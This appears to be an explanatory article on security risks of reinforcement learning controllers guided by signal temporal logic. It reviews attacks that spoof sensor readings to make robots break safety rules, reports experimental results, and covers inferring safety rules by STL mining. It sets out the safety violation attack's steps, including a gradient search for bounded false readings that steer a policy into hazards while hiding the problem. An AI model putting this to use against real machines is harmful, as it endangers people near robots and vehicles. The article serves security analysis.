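# Security risks of reinforcement learning controllers guided by signal temporal logic

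## What is an STL-guided reinforcement learning controller, and what does its specification promise?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. An engineer can use it to write "always stay more than 2 m from an obstacle" as a formula, and a program can check a recording of a machine's behaviour against that formula. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, with a numerical reward for good behaviour. Researchers have combined the two for about a decade. They derive the reward from the formula, and training searches for a controller that satisfies it. This controller is called STL-guided, and the formula is its specification.

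Designers combine reinforcement learning with STL because hand-written rewards are easy to get wrong. *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) gives an example from cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The usual reward gives one point for every time step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays within 2 units of the centre. Policies trained on it typically let the cart drift slowly sideways until the episode ends, which earns the full reward but would be unsafe on a real machine. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh replaced this reward with an STL formula that required tighter limits on angle and position and a return to near-standstill.

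A specification of this kind looks like a safety guarantee. It is something weaker, and the difference matters once somebody tampers with the sensors.

### The control loop

STL-guided controllers are meant for cyber-physical systems, such as cars, drones, robot arms and industrial plants, in which software acts on the physical world. Sensors measure distances, speeds or temperatures. An estimator uses these measurements to estimate the system's state, such as its position and velocity. The policy, usually a neural network, maps that estimate to an action, such as a steering angle or a motor current. Actuators carry out the action, and the sensors measure the result. In Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's quadrotor simulation, this cycle repeats 200 times a second.

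The policy therefore has access to the machine's true state only through observations. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) state this explicitly in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, but then assume that ordinary sensor noise is negligible and use one symbol for both the observation and the state. This simplification is common and does little harm in a simulator, which gives the policy exact numbers. On a real machine the observation can differ from the state, and sensor spoofing creates such a difference by making a sensor or its data channel report something false.

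### Reward, and reward with a limit

At each time step t the system is in a state s, the policy π chooses an action u, and the training program pays a reward r. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, uₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over many runs, which differ because starting positions and the system's responses vary.

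A single reward has to express both the task and the safety rule, and the designer must guess how many points a collision should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning separates them. It adds a cost c, for example 1 for every step spent inside a hazard, and holds the expected total cost below a limit d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · r ] while keeping E[ Σ γᵗ · c ] ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is to attach a price λ to the cost and to adjust the price during training:

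minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ · r ] − λ · ( E[ Σ γᵗ · c ] − d )

While the policy exceeds the limit, the penalty rises and training pushes the policy towards caution. Once the policy is within the limit, the penalty falls. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the constrained algorithms that Jiang and colleagues tested, combines this scheme with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. It does not need an STL formula. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still enter the hazard in some runs.

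### The formula and its score

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004. In 2010, Alexandre Donzé and Maler extended it to give a number, the robustness value ρ, as well as a yes or no. The value is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size is the margin. The name can mislead in a security context, because a high robustness value does not mean resistance to attack.

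The calculation starts from simple inequalities and works upwards through the formula.

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) < d | a measured quantity is below a threshold | d − f(s) |
| not φ | φ is false | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold | the minimum of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds | the maximum of the two values |
| always φ | φ holds at every moment of a time window | the minimum over the window |
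| eventually φ | φ holds at least once in the window | the maximum over the window |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | φ₂ comes true within the window and φ₁ holds up to then | for each candidate moment, the minimum of φ₂'s value then and φ₁'s values before; the maximum of these over all candidates |

The rules for the temporal operators follow from those for "and" and "or". "Always" is a chain of "and" across time, so its score is the score at the weakest moment, while "eventually" is a chain of "or", so its score is the score at the best moment.

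Most of the controllers in this literature have a specification with two parts, a goal and a safety rule:

Φ = eventually (goal) and always (safe)

Jiang and colleagues study this form almost exclusively and acknowledge that it leaves out tasks with several goals. STL can express more, as in their cart-pole test, which requires the cart to stay within 0.4 m of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright for five seconds. Within the first two seconds, the pole must also come within 0.05 radians of vertical and stay there for a second. The score takes the minimum across these requirements, comparing metres with radians as if they were the same unit, so the choice of units determines which requirement dominates.

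### A worked example

For example, a small robot might have to come within 1 m of a target while staying more than 2 m from an obstacle. At any moment, the robustness value of the goal is 1 minus the target distance, and that of the safety rule is the obstacle distance minus 2. The sensor readings cover four time steps. The two right-hand columns show the actual situation if the obstacle sensor overstates the distance by 1 m.

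| Step | Target distance (m) | Goal value | Reported obstacle distance (m) | Reported safety value | True obstacle distance (m) | True safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

"Eventually" takes the highest goal value, 0.4, and "always" takes the lowest reported safety value, 0.5. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the specification scores 0.4 and the run counts as a success. With the true distances, the lowest safety value is −0.5, so the whole run scores −0.5. The robot broke its safety rule, but a program that computes the score from the reported distances does not detect the violation.

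*Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) describes this margin, the robustness value, as the radius of the largest ball that fits around the recorded trajectory without leaving the set of satisfying trajectories. In the example, the verdict would hold even if every recorded distance were wrong, as long as each error was less than 0.4 m. This guarantee applies only to a finished recording. In a running control loop, the policy reacts to each wrong reading and the machine takes a different path, so the later distances change by amounts that the margin does not limit.

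### How the score becomes a reward

The simplest method recomputes the score at every time step from the run so far and pays it out as the reward. Jiang and colleagues do this in PointGoal, a simulated task in which a point-shaped robot has to reach one goal and avoid three hazards:

rewardₜ = minimum of ( best goal value up to t, worst safety value up to t )

For the distances reported in the example, the rule gives rewards of −7, −4, −1 and 0.4. The first three are simply the goal values, and they would have been the same whether the robot cleared the obstacle by 4 m or by 10 cm. Even if the robot had cut through the forbidden zone at step 1, with a safety value of −0.5, the reward would still have been −7. The violation would affect the reward only later, when the goal value rises above −0.5 and the reward stays at −0.5.

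This is the shadowing problem: under a plain minimum, an improvement in one part of the formula has no effect on the score unless that part happens to be the worst. The minimum also has kinks where one part takes over from another, and a small change in the trajectory can then change the direction in which training pushes. Researchers have proposed several smoother replacements. The one by Singh and Saha takes the average of the parts and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap δ between the best and the worst:

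ρ(and) = ( Σ ρᵢ − δ · erf(μδ) ) / n

Here n is the number of parts, erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises towards 1, and μ is a tuning constant set to 0.3.

A score is sound if its sign always matches whether the specification was met. Singh and Saha cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no rule for "and" can be both sound and smooth if it must also return the common value when all parts are equal. Singh and Saha's own rule is smooth but not sound. Suppose the robot ends 0.1 m from the target after passing 1.8 m from the obstacle, so that the goal part scores 0.9 and the safety part −0.2. The plain minimum is −0.2, but the smoothed "and" gives about +0.15, so a run that violated the safety requirement counts as passing.

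Singh and Saha argue that this does not matter in a reward, which is used to steer training, and they judge the finished controllers by the plain minimum. Their results mostly support this. They trained controllers for six simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots and tested each in 100 runs. On the one-legged hopper, the controller trained with the smoothed score kept the safety rule in all 100 runs and covered a distance of 17.3, while the one trained with the plain minimum kept it in 99 runs and covered 12.1. Reusing the smoothed score as a safety monitor is a problem, however, because a positive value no longer means that every part of the formula holds.

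### Longer tasks

Even with smoothing, the score of an STL formula depends on the whole history of a run, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward. A robot told to visit A and then B has to remember whether it has been to A. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh scored short slices of the trajectory, 15 samples long in the cart-pole case. Other methods append past states to the policy's input, but this becomes unmanageable as the time windows grow.

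Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give the policy a memory by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite set of locations and a clock. If the formula requires a return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target, visiting the target starts a timer. A return in time moves the automaton to an accepting location, and a late return moves it to a rejecting one. The policy receives the current locations and clock readings along with the observation, and the reward depends on how much of the automaton's weight is in accepting locations. In five simulated environments, from cart-pole to a robotic hand, the method reached a satisfaction rate of 1 on a task of ordered visits with a safety rule. When the 30-step deadline was added, it matched or came close to that rate, while satisfaction rates dropped sharply for policies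 trained directly on the robustness value.

*TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization; Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) handles open-ended timing differently. "Eventually reach A and eventually reach B" leaves open when each visit should happen, so the algorithm chooses definite times, say A at step 35 and B at step 120, and trains the policy to meet them. The reward adds terms for closeness to the current subgoal, for completing each subgoal and for finishing the task, and subtracts a penalty for breaking an avoidance rule. The method succeeded in 86.46% of test cases on a simulated quadrotor and 61.57% on a simulated four-legged robot, while most rival methods stayed below 10% on these systems.

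In an ablation in the same work, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, using the STL score alone as the reward gave a success rate of 11.73% on a simple two-dimensional system, against 88.99% for the full method. So the recent methods that perform best on long tasks now maximise a reward that engineers build from the formula, with weights they choose, instead of the robustness value itself. In most of the TGPO experiments, completing a subgoal earned 20 points, and breaking an avoidance rule lost 3 points at every step from then on. Engineers are therefore partly back to guessing how heavily to penalise a collision, which STL was supposed to make unnecessary.

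The automaton memory also creates a security risk that its designers do not discuss. Once the policy is in use, the memory updates from observations, so a false reading can start or stop a timer or record a visit that never took place. The error persists after the reading returns to normal.

### What the specification promises

When a manufacturer describes its robot as trained to satisfy an STL safety specification, this literally means only that someone wrote the specification as a formula and rewarded the policy for satisfying it. The policy may not have learned to do so. One of the scores that Singh and Saha compared is sound by their own classification, yet the hopper trained on it broke the safety rule in all 100 test runs. They also point out that a formula no controller could satisfy can still be useful for training, so the manufacturer's description can be true even if the formula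 is unsatisfiable. The trained network also does not contain the formula in any form that blocks a bad action at run time. That requires a separate component, a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe.

Test results are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues report that their undisturbed policies reached the goal in more than 95% of runs in PointGoal and in a second task, CarCircle, where a car must circle without hitting a wall. The violation rate, the share of runs that break the safety part of the specification, was below 2% in these tasks and below 1% in two classical control problems, a motor and a bicycle model. Many of Singh and Saha's controllers kept the safety rule in at least 99 of 100 runs. These results are good for a learned controller but would be modest evidence in a safety case. Even 100 runs without a violation are compatible, at the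 95% confidence level, with a true violation rate of about 3%. A controller can also score well on safety by doing very little. For example, one simulated four-legged robot in the same comparison had a perfect safety record but hardly moved.

More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they would still use random starting points and sensors that no one has tampered with. An attacker picks the sensor readings that do the most damage, so a low violation rate under random conditions does not limit how high the rate could be under attack.

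A proof would be stronger still, but the training methods described here do not provide one for the controllers they produce. Bozkurt and colleagues come closest, showing that a policy which attains the maximum expected return of 1 under their reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. But training is not guaranteed to reach that maximum, and no finite set of test runs can establish that the expected return is exactly 1 rather than 0.999. Meng and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee of converging to a global optimum.

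Even where the condition holds, the theorem covers the system as modelled, with observations used in place of states. The "perturbations" that Bozkurt and colleagues build into their reward are modelled random noise. For example, a state exactly on the edge of a region counts as inside it with probability one half, which encourages the policy to stay away from edges. This is a sensible way to handle noise, but it guarantees nothing against an adversary who chooses each error based on how the policy will react.

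### What the attacker knows and how far the readings can move

Any claim about resistance to sensor attacks depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows and how large the false readings are. Jiang and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker knows the policy, which determines the action for a given observation, and the system's dynamics, which determine where that action leads. A white-box attacker knows both, a grey-box attacker knows one, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

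In all these cases, even the black-box attacker knows the STL specification and can read and alter every sensor value. The black-box attacker can also use the training environment to build a substitute for the policy. These assumptions fit an insider, or someone with a good copy of the simulator, better than a stranger with a radio transmitter.

The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one observed quantity at one time step. Jiang and colleagues test bounds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. They give no units, so the bounds are hard to apply to a physical sensor. A bound of 0.15 could mean 15 cm or 15% of the sensor's full range, and those are very different attacks. The bound applies separately at each step, so an attacker can push the same reading in the same direction throughout a run, and a PointGoal run may last 10,000 steps.

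In the obstacle example, a bound of 0.15 m would rule out the false reading of 1 m and prevent misreporting alone from turning the recorded safety margin of 0.5 m negative. An attacker under that bound would have to feed the policy small errors that each lead it to choose a slightly worse action, until the robot actually enters the forbidden zone. Such attacks raised the violation rate in all four systems on which Jiang and colleagues trained STL-guided policies for the two-part specification.

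## Can false sensor readings make the controller break its own safety rule?

In simulation, false sensor readings can make the controller break its own safety rule, and the errors do not have to be large. The most detailed evidence comes from the safety violation attack (SVA), which Jiang and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024 and extended in a journal version in January 2026. At every time step, the attacker works out which action would most lower the safety score, then alters the sensor readings slightly so that the policy chooses something close to that action. With a perturbation bound of 0.15 and an attacker who knew both the policy and the dynamics, the controller broke its safety rule in 74.6% of runs on PointGoal and 90.4% on CarCircle. When the attacker knew neither, the rates were 38.6% and 19.2%, and the CarCircle rate was barely higher than with older attacks.

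### How the attacker chooses the false readings

The attacker is looking for a false observation that leads to a next state with the lowest possible safety score. Searching for it directly is hard, because the neural network between the observation and the action responds in complicated ways. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. The first ignores the sensors and looks for the most harmful action u′:

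choose u′ to minimise: the safety score of the next state, p(s, u′)

Here p is the dynamics. In PointGoal, the safety score is the distance to the nearest hazard minus the hazard's radius, so u′ is the action that takes the robot closest to a hazard in one step.

The second stage looks for a false observation s′ that makes the policy π choose this action, or one like it:

choose s′ to minimise: ‖π(s′) − u′‖, while |s′ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

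The double bars stand for the distance between two actions. Because the policy is a neural network, the attacker can compute its gradient to find whether raising or lowering each reading would bring the policy's action closer to u′. The attacker shifts each reading slightly in that direction, limits its total change to ε, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The goal score calculated from the false readings must also be higher than the one calculated from the true readings, so that the task appears to be going well.

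For example, suppose a policy would steer a robot 5 degrees to the left to clear an obstacle, and the most harmful action is 20 degrees to the right. Within the bound, the attacker may only get the policy to steer straight ahead. The robot ends up slightly closer to the obstacle than it would have been, and the attacker repeats the search from the new position.

An attacker who does not know the policy trains a substitute in the same environment, with the same specification, and computes the gradient on that. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes on similar inputs, though the match is imperfect. An attacker who does not know the dynamics cannot predict the next state, and so trains an adversary model instead. This is a second reinforcement learning agent, whose reward comes from the safety rule turned upside down:

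original rule: always (safe)
adversary's rule: eventually (not safe)

The adversary model then supplies the harmful action at each step. The black-box attack uses both the substitute policy and the adversary model.

Jiang and colleagues define the adversary model as one that can always supply an action that forces a violation. Training does not guarantee this, and in many states no single action leads to a collision. They acknowledge that the version with known dynamics picks the worst action only for the next step, and that a sequence of actions planned in advance might do more damage.

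### What the attacker needs

The attack depends on a good deal of access, as the following list shows.

| The attacker can … | Use in the attack |
|---|---|
| read the specification | to score how unsafe a possible next state is, or to train the adversary model |
| read every sensor value before the policy receives it | to start each search from the true observation |
| overwrite every sensor value, at every time step, by up to ε | to influence the policy's action |
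| compute gradients of the policy, or train a substitute for it | to find the readings that lead to the harmful action |
| predict the next state, or train an adversary model | to find the harmful action |
| finish the search within one control cycle | to deliver the false readings in time |
| act without any check on readings or actions | to keep the attack going until the machine breaks the rule |

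Jiang and colleagues explicitly state the assumptions about knowledge and sensor access. The last two rows follow from their set-up. They worked in simulation, where the next step can wait for the attacker's calculation, and their controllers had no detector or shield. Timing could matter on a real machine. For example, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's quadrotor controller runs 200 times a second, which would leave the attacker 5 ms for the whole search.

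Sensor access is the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet. The PointGoal robot receives 44 values, as Jiang, Liu and Kong explain in the companion paper *Demo*. These include 32 lidar readings (laser distance measurements), 16 of the hazards and 16 of the goal. The attacker is allowed to change all 44 values at each of up to 10,000 steps. Someone who can only spoof the lidar, or only interfere for a few seconds, has far less control over the robot's inputs, and the experiments do not cover such cases. Prior knowledge of the specification is less essential, since an attacker may be able to infer it from recorded behaviour. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explore this approach in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*.

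### Why a lower reward need not mean a crash

Researchers designed most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning to reduce the reward. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for an attacker who wants to cause an accident. Before a robot reaches its destination, its goal score is negative, say −3, and its safety score is normally positive, say 0.8. The reward is the smaller of the two, −3, so an attacker can reduce it by pushing the goal score down to −3.5. Because of the shadowing problem, lowering the safety score does not change the reward, even if a collision brings the safety score down to −0.2. Under such an attack the robot may wander or arrive late, but the attacker gains nothing at that moment by making it crash.

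The SVA paper claims to prove that SVA is more effective than reward-lowering attacks against STL-guided controllers. Its derivation shows only that an attacker who minimises the current reward has no reason to target safety while the goal score is lower than the safety score. The paper acknowledges that SVA cannot guarantee a violation in every run, and its evidence that SVA causes more violations is experimental.

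The argument also fails when the safety score is lower than the goal score. If the robot has reached its destination with a goal score of 0.5 and its safety score is 0.2, the reward is 0.2, and the attacker lowers it by driving the robot towards the obstacle. The attacker may also drive the robot into a hazard just before it arrives. If the goal score is −0.1 and a hazard is close by, driving the robot into the hazard to a depth of 0.3 lowers the reward to −0.3, which may be a larger reduction than the attacker could achieve by holding the robot back.

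Moreover, the older attacks in the experiments do not simply minimise the current reward. The gradient attack uses a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action, and searches for readings that lower this estimate. The learned attack trains an adversary over whole runs, using the controller's reward multiplied by −1 as the adversary's reward. The maximum-action-difference attack ignores the reward and pushes the policy's action as far as possible from the one it would otherwise have chosen. An attacker who considers whole runs can also gain from a collision, because the collision caps later reward.

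On cart-pole, an attack that lowers the reward also tends to break the safety rule, because failing at the task and breaking the rule are almost the same event. At bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, none of the four attacks Jiang and colleagues tried had any effect. At 0.03, the learned reward-lowering attack cut the share of runs that satisfied the specification from 100% to zero. The black-box SVA cut it to 54%, the maximum-action-difference attack to 66% and the gradient attack to 78%. Whether a reward-lowering attack is dangerous therefore depends on how closely the task and the safety rule are linked.

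Experiments on constrained reinforcement learning support the point that low reward does not necessarily mean danger. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that the maximum-action-difference attack reduced the reward but often failed to cause safety violations. It did less harm than random noise on a circling task with a simulated car. Their explanation is that a policy that performs badly may also stay away from risky areas.

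An attacker can also choose false readings that raise the reward instead of lowering it. This can be dangerous because unsafe behaviour often earns more reward. A car rewarded for speed, for example, earns more when it ignores the speed limit. On a task of this kind, with a bound of 0.05, the maximum-reward attack increased the average safety cost per run from 0.16 to 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. Another attack, which directly maximises the safety cost, also reached 184. An operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement under both attacks.

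### Results on four simulated systems

Jiang and colleagues tested SVA on STL-guided controllers for the four systems introduced earlier: PointGoal, CarCircle, a DC motor and a bicycle model. The CarCircle car moves inside a circle of radius 1.5 with two short walls. The motor must turn to a target angle while avoiding two forbidden ones. The bicycle model, a simplified vehicle model, must reach a target speed and steering angle.

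Each attack had 500 runs at each bound, all from random starting points. A run ended when the system reached its goal, broke the safety rule or ran out of time. The time limit was 10,000 steps in PointGoal, 5,000 in CarCircle and 50 in the other two. Without an attack, all four violation rates were below 2%. The table gives the rates at the largest bound, 0.15. Its last column covers the gradient, learned and maximum-action-difference attacks.

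| System | SVA, policy and dynamics known | SVA, only policy known | SVA, only dynamics known | SVA, neither known | Three older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 74.6% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 38.6% | 6.8–11.4% |
| CarCircle | 90.4% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 19.2% | 10.4–16.8% |
| DC motor | 46.0% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 16.4–21.2% |
| Bicycle model | 46.2% | 38.6% | 35.6% | 28.8% | 20.0–23.0% |

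The white-box figures are the strongest evidence that these controllers are vulnerable. The policies were safe in nearly every normal run, but the right sequence of bounded errors made two of them fail most of the time. The violation rate depends heavily on the size of the bound. At a bound of 0.01, the white-box rate was only 5.6% on PointGoal and between 18% and 24% on the other three systems.

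The attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows, and the effect varies by system. On CarCircle, an attacker who knew the policy but not the dynamics had a success rate of 32.6%, compared with 90.4% for one who knew both, so the adversary model was a poor replacement for the real dynamics. On the motor, not knowing the dynamics lowered the success rate by only about 5 percentage points, while not knowing the policy lowered it by more than 20.

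Jiang and colleagues ran the older attacks in black-box form, so the fair comparison is with the black-box SVA. It is clearly better only on PointGoal, with 38.6% against at most 11.4%. The difference is much smaller on CarCircle, at 19.2% against 16.8%, and on the motor, at 22.4% against 21.2%. With 500 runs per setting, these two small differences could easily be chance.

The older attacks may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Like SVA, they were not allowed to lower the reported goal score, but the reward-lowering attacker in the theoretical argument succeeds by choosing readings that do lower it. The older attacks were supposed to prevent the robot from reaching its goal and mostly failed, so they are not a demanding benchmark. At a bound of 0.15 on PointGoal, the robot still reached its goal in 84% to 88% of runs under these attacks, compared with more than 95% without an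 attack and 50.4% under the black-box SVA.

A more serious omission is a control with random errors of the same size in the readings. Without one, it is unclear how much of the black-box result comes from aiming the errors. Random errors alone could account for a substantial share, judging by *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes all three SVA authors. The study tested constrained policies on four simulated driving and flying tasks, in runs of up to 300 steps. Without interference, the average number of steps in violation was below 1 on every task. With uniform random errors of up to 0.10, it rose to between 12 and 129. Aimed errors did more damage, but a policy trained only on exact readings may break its safety rule simply because the readings are poor.

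In the published results for the learned attack, the share of runs that reached the goal is identical on the motor and the bicycle model at all four bounds (86.8%, 82.4%, 77.2% and 66.8%). The violation rates are identical at three of the four. Two different systems are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one set may have been copied by mistake. This does not affect the SVA results, but the motor's figure of 21.2% for the strongest older attack may be wrong.

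### Controllers trained with a separate safety cost

Controllers that are not guided by STL are also at risk. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues attacked policies trained with four constrained reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO) and first-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS). The comparison includes black-box versions of Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute critic to estimate future cost or reward. The violation rates below are again for a bound of 0.15.

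| Task | Training method | White-box SVA | Black-box SVA | Black-box maximum-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | STL-guided | 74.6% | 38.6% | not tested |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 72.6% | 19.8% | 23.6% |
| PointGoal | CPO | 67.4% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| PointGoal | CVPO | 80.4% | 19.2% | 33.1% |
| PointGoal | FOCOPS | 71.8% | 27.4% | 41.6% |
| CarCircle | STL-guided | 90.4% | 19.2% | not tested |
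| CarCircle | PPO-Lagrangian | 65.8% | 22.0% | 54.3% |
| CarCircle | CPO | 56.4% | 18.4% | 47.6% |
| CarCircle | CVPO | 55.2% | 17.6% | 47.0% |
| CarCircle | FOCOPS | 58.8% | 19.2% | 50.4% |

On PointGoal, the white-box attack damages constrained policies about as much as the STL-guided one, but on CarCircle the STL-guided policy does considerably worse. Using a formal specification therefore gave no visible protection against an attacker with full knowledge. However, the comparison omits the constrained policies' violation rates without an attack. CPO had a violation rate of 20.8% on PointGoal under the black-box SVA at a bound of only 0.01, and some of that may be the policy's normal behaviour.

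Both training approaches do little to make the policy stay far from hazards. Liu and colleagues proved, under idealised conditions, that if breaking the rule earns extra reward, the best constrained policy uses its entire cost allowance. That policy operates at the limit, so a small disturbance can push it over. The STL reward in PointGoal has a similar effect because of the shadowing problem, in which passing a hazard by a wide margin usually earns no more than passing it narrowly.

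Jiang and colleagues conclude that STL-guided controllers are more resilient to reward-lowering attacks than constrained ones, as their theory predicts. At a bound of 0.15, their results support this on only one of the two tasks. On PointGoal, the three older attacks achieved 6.8% to 11.4% against the STL-guided policy and 12.4% to 19.0% against the constrained policies. On CarCircle, they achieved 10.4% to 16.8% against the STL-guided policy and 8.6% to 13.6% against the constrained policies, so the STL-guided policy was, if anything, more vulnerable.

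The maximum-cost attack's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that SVA is more effective. Across four algorithms, two tasks and four bounds, the maximum-cost attack caused a higher violation rate than the black-box SVA in 31 of 32 cases. On CarCircle at the largest bound, its violation rate was more than twice as high for every algorithm. At a bound of 0.10 on the same task, the black-box maximum-cost attack had nearly the same violation rate as the white-box SVA against PPO-Lagrangian (47.5% and 47.6%) and CPO (43.0% and 43.2%). The maximum-reward attack beat the black-box SVA in 24 of the 32 cases. In their discussion, Jiang and colleagues compare the black-box SVA only with the three older attacks, which it beats.

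Some of the rates for these two attacks, such as 12.9%, cannot come from 500 runs, which would give only multiples of 0.2%. Evidently, either the number of runs was different or the figures are averages. But most of the gaps on CarCircle are too large for this to change the overall conclusion.

SVA's two stages plausibly explain the difference. SVA first picks one harmful action, then looks for readings that bring the policy's action as close to it as possible. If no readings within the bound produce that action, the closest one they can produce may not be the most harmful one they can produce. The maximum-cost attack avoids this problem by searching directly for the readings whose resulting action has the highest expected cost.

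These experiments don't show which attack is stronger against STL-guided controllers, because Jiang and colleagues used the maximum-cost attack only on constrained policies. An attacker could also train a cost critic for an STL-guided controller by counting each step in which the safety score is negative. SVA alone is therefore not a worst-case test of such a controller. On CarCircle, testing the PPO-Lagrangian policy with only the black-box SVA would have found a violation rate of 22%, while another black-box attack reached 54%. Jiang and colleagues suggest robust training as a defence, but a policy that has learned to withstand SVA may still fail against the maximum-cost attack.

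### What counts as a violation, and what counts as stealth

Jiang and colleagues count an attack as effective if the *perturbed* observations violate the safety rule. This is a strange choice, because a collision depends on where the machine really is. In the earlier example, the robot's readings overstated its distance from the obstacle and showed no violation, so the attack would count as a failure. An attack that made a safe robot report a collision would count as a success.

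Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the increase in actual safety cost, with the true states left unchanged, and Fan and colleagues likewise score the system's real movements. The SVA experiments probably did something similar, since the optimisation problem behind the attack uses the true next state, and pictures in the companion paper by Jiang and colleagues show the robot touching a hazard and the car hitting a wall. However, Jiang and colleagues do not specify which trajectory they used to calculate the violation rates. If they used the one reported by the sensors, some of the violations may have been near misses, and some real collisions may be missing from the count.

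Their definition of "stealthy" is also narrower than the usual one, requiring only that no reading changes by more than ε and that the reported goal score does not fall below the true one at the same moment. They checked the goal score on PointGoal and CarCircle by plotting one observation history for each of the four versions of the attack. An operator would not have the true score but could compare the run with normal ones. Under the white-box attack on PointGoal at a bound of 0.15, the robot reached its goal in only 19.6% of runs, which would be hard to overlook for long.

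They did not test the attack against a residual detector, which compares each reading with the value a model predicts. SVA does not require successive false readings to fit a physically possible movement, so such a detector might catch the attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could add that requirement to the search, but would probably cause fewer violations.

The stealth condition also doesn't cover the safety score, which the controller could monitor. If the hazard distance is one of the readings and can be wrong by at most 0.15, the reported margin at the moment of a collision can't exceed 0.15. A monitor that stopped the robot at a somewhat larger margin, to leave room for braking, would prevent these collisions, but it would also interrupt some normal runs that pass close to a hazard. This works only while the error limit holds. The experiments impose that limit on the attacker,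 but someone who has taken over a real sensor channel may be able to report any distance.

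## Does it help to keep the safety rule and the policy secret?

Keeping a simple safety rule secret helps very little, because an attacker can work it out from recordings of the machine behaving safely. Keeping the policy and the dynamics secret has lowered attackers' success in most published tests. On PointGoal, it roughly halved SVA's violation rate. That advantage may not last, since a newer attack did serious damage with 20 recorded runs and no access to the policy.

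### Inferring the rule from safe runs

STL mining recovers a formula from recorded behaviour, and engineers developed it for ordinary purposes. The thesis *Specification Mining for Cyber Physical Systems* explains that formal rules are often unavailable because they are hard to write by hand for complex systems. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) use STL mining to build safety monitors for self-driving cars.

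In the most common version, a person supplies a template such as "always stay more than d metres from people", and an algorithm fills in d. The algorithm guesses a value and computes the robustness value of every recorded run. It loosens the limit if any run violates the formula and tightens it if every run satisfies it. It stops when the run with the smallest margin only just passes.

Suppose a robot's closest approaches to people in three safe runs were 2.6, 2.3 and 2.05 m. The algorithm would estimate a minimum distance just below 2.05 m, which is good if the real rule is 2 m. If the robot had never come within 3 m of anyone, the estimate would be about 3 m. Mining finds the limits of what the machine did, which match the rule only if the machine went as far as the rule allowed.

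Fan and colleagues used STL mining to attack constrained policies on three simulated systems. They recorded 100 episodes of each, or about 100,000 time steps.

| System | Quantity | True limit | Inferred limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | position between two walls | −1 and 1 m | −1.0086 and 1.0086 m |
| Swimmer | forward speed | 0.2282 m/s | 0.2265 m/s |
| Swimmer | sideways position | −1 and 1 m | −0.936 and 1.013 m |
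| PointGoal | lidar reading (higher means closer) | not given in these units | 0.9218 |

The tasks made these limits easy to find. PointCircle rewards the robot for staying near the edge of a circle with a radius of 1.5 m, which leads it towards the walls at 1 m. The swimmer gets more reward for going faster, so it travels close to its speed limit. It gets no reward for drifting sideways, and the estimate of its sideways limit was up to 6% off.

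Fan and colleagues describe their attack as needing no prior knowledge of the safety constraints, but their attacker sees the cost signal, which marks every step at which the policy breaks its safety rule. The attacker uses this signal to discard unsafe episodes. The signal is part of training, and there is no obvious reason for a deployed machine to transmit it. An attacker without it would lose little if the policy were nearly always safe, because almost every recording would be usable anyway.

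The attacker also writes the template, so they must already know which quantities the rule limits and which readings contain them. These are easy to guess for walls and speed limits, but would be much harder to guess for a rule about the order or timing of several events. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a poor template could make the attack miss the most serious weaknesses.

### What the inferred rule is worth to an attacker

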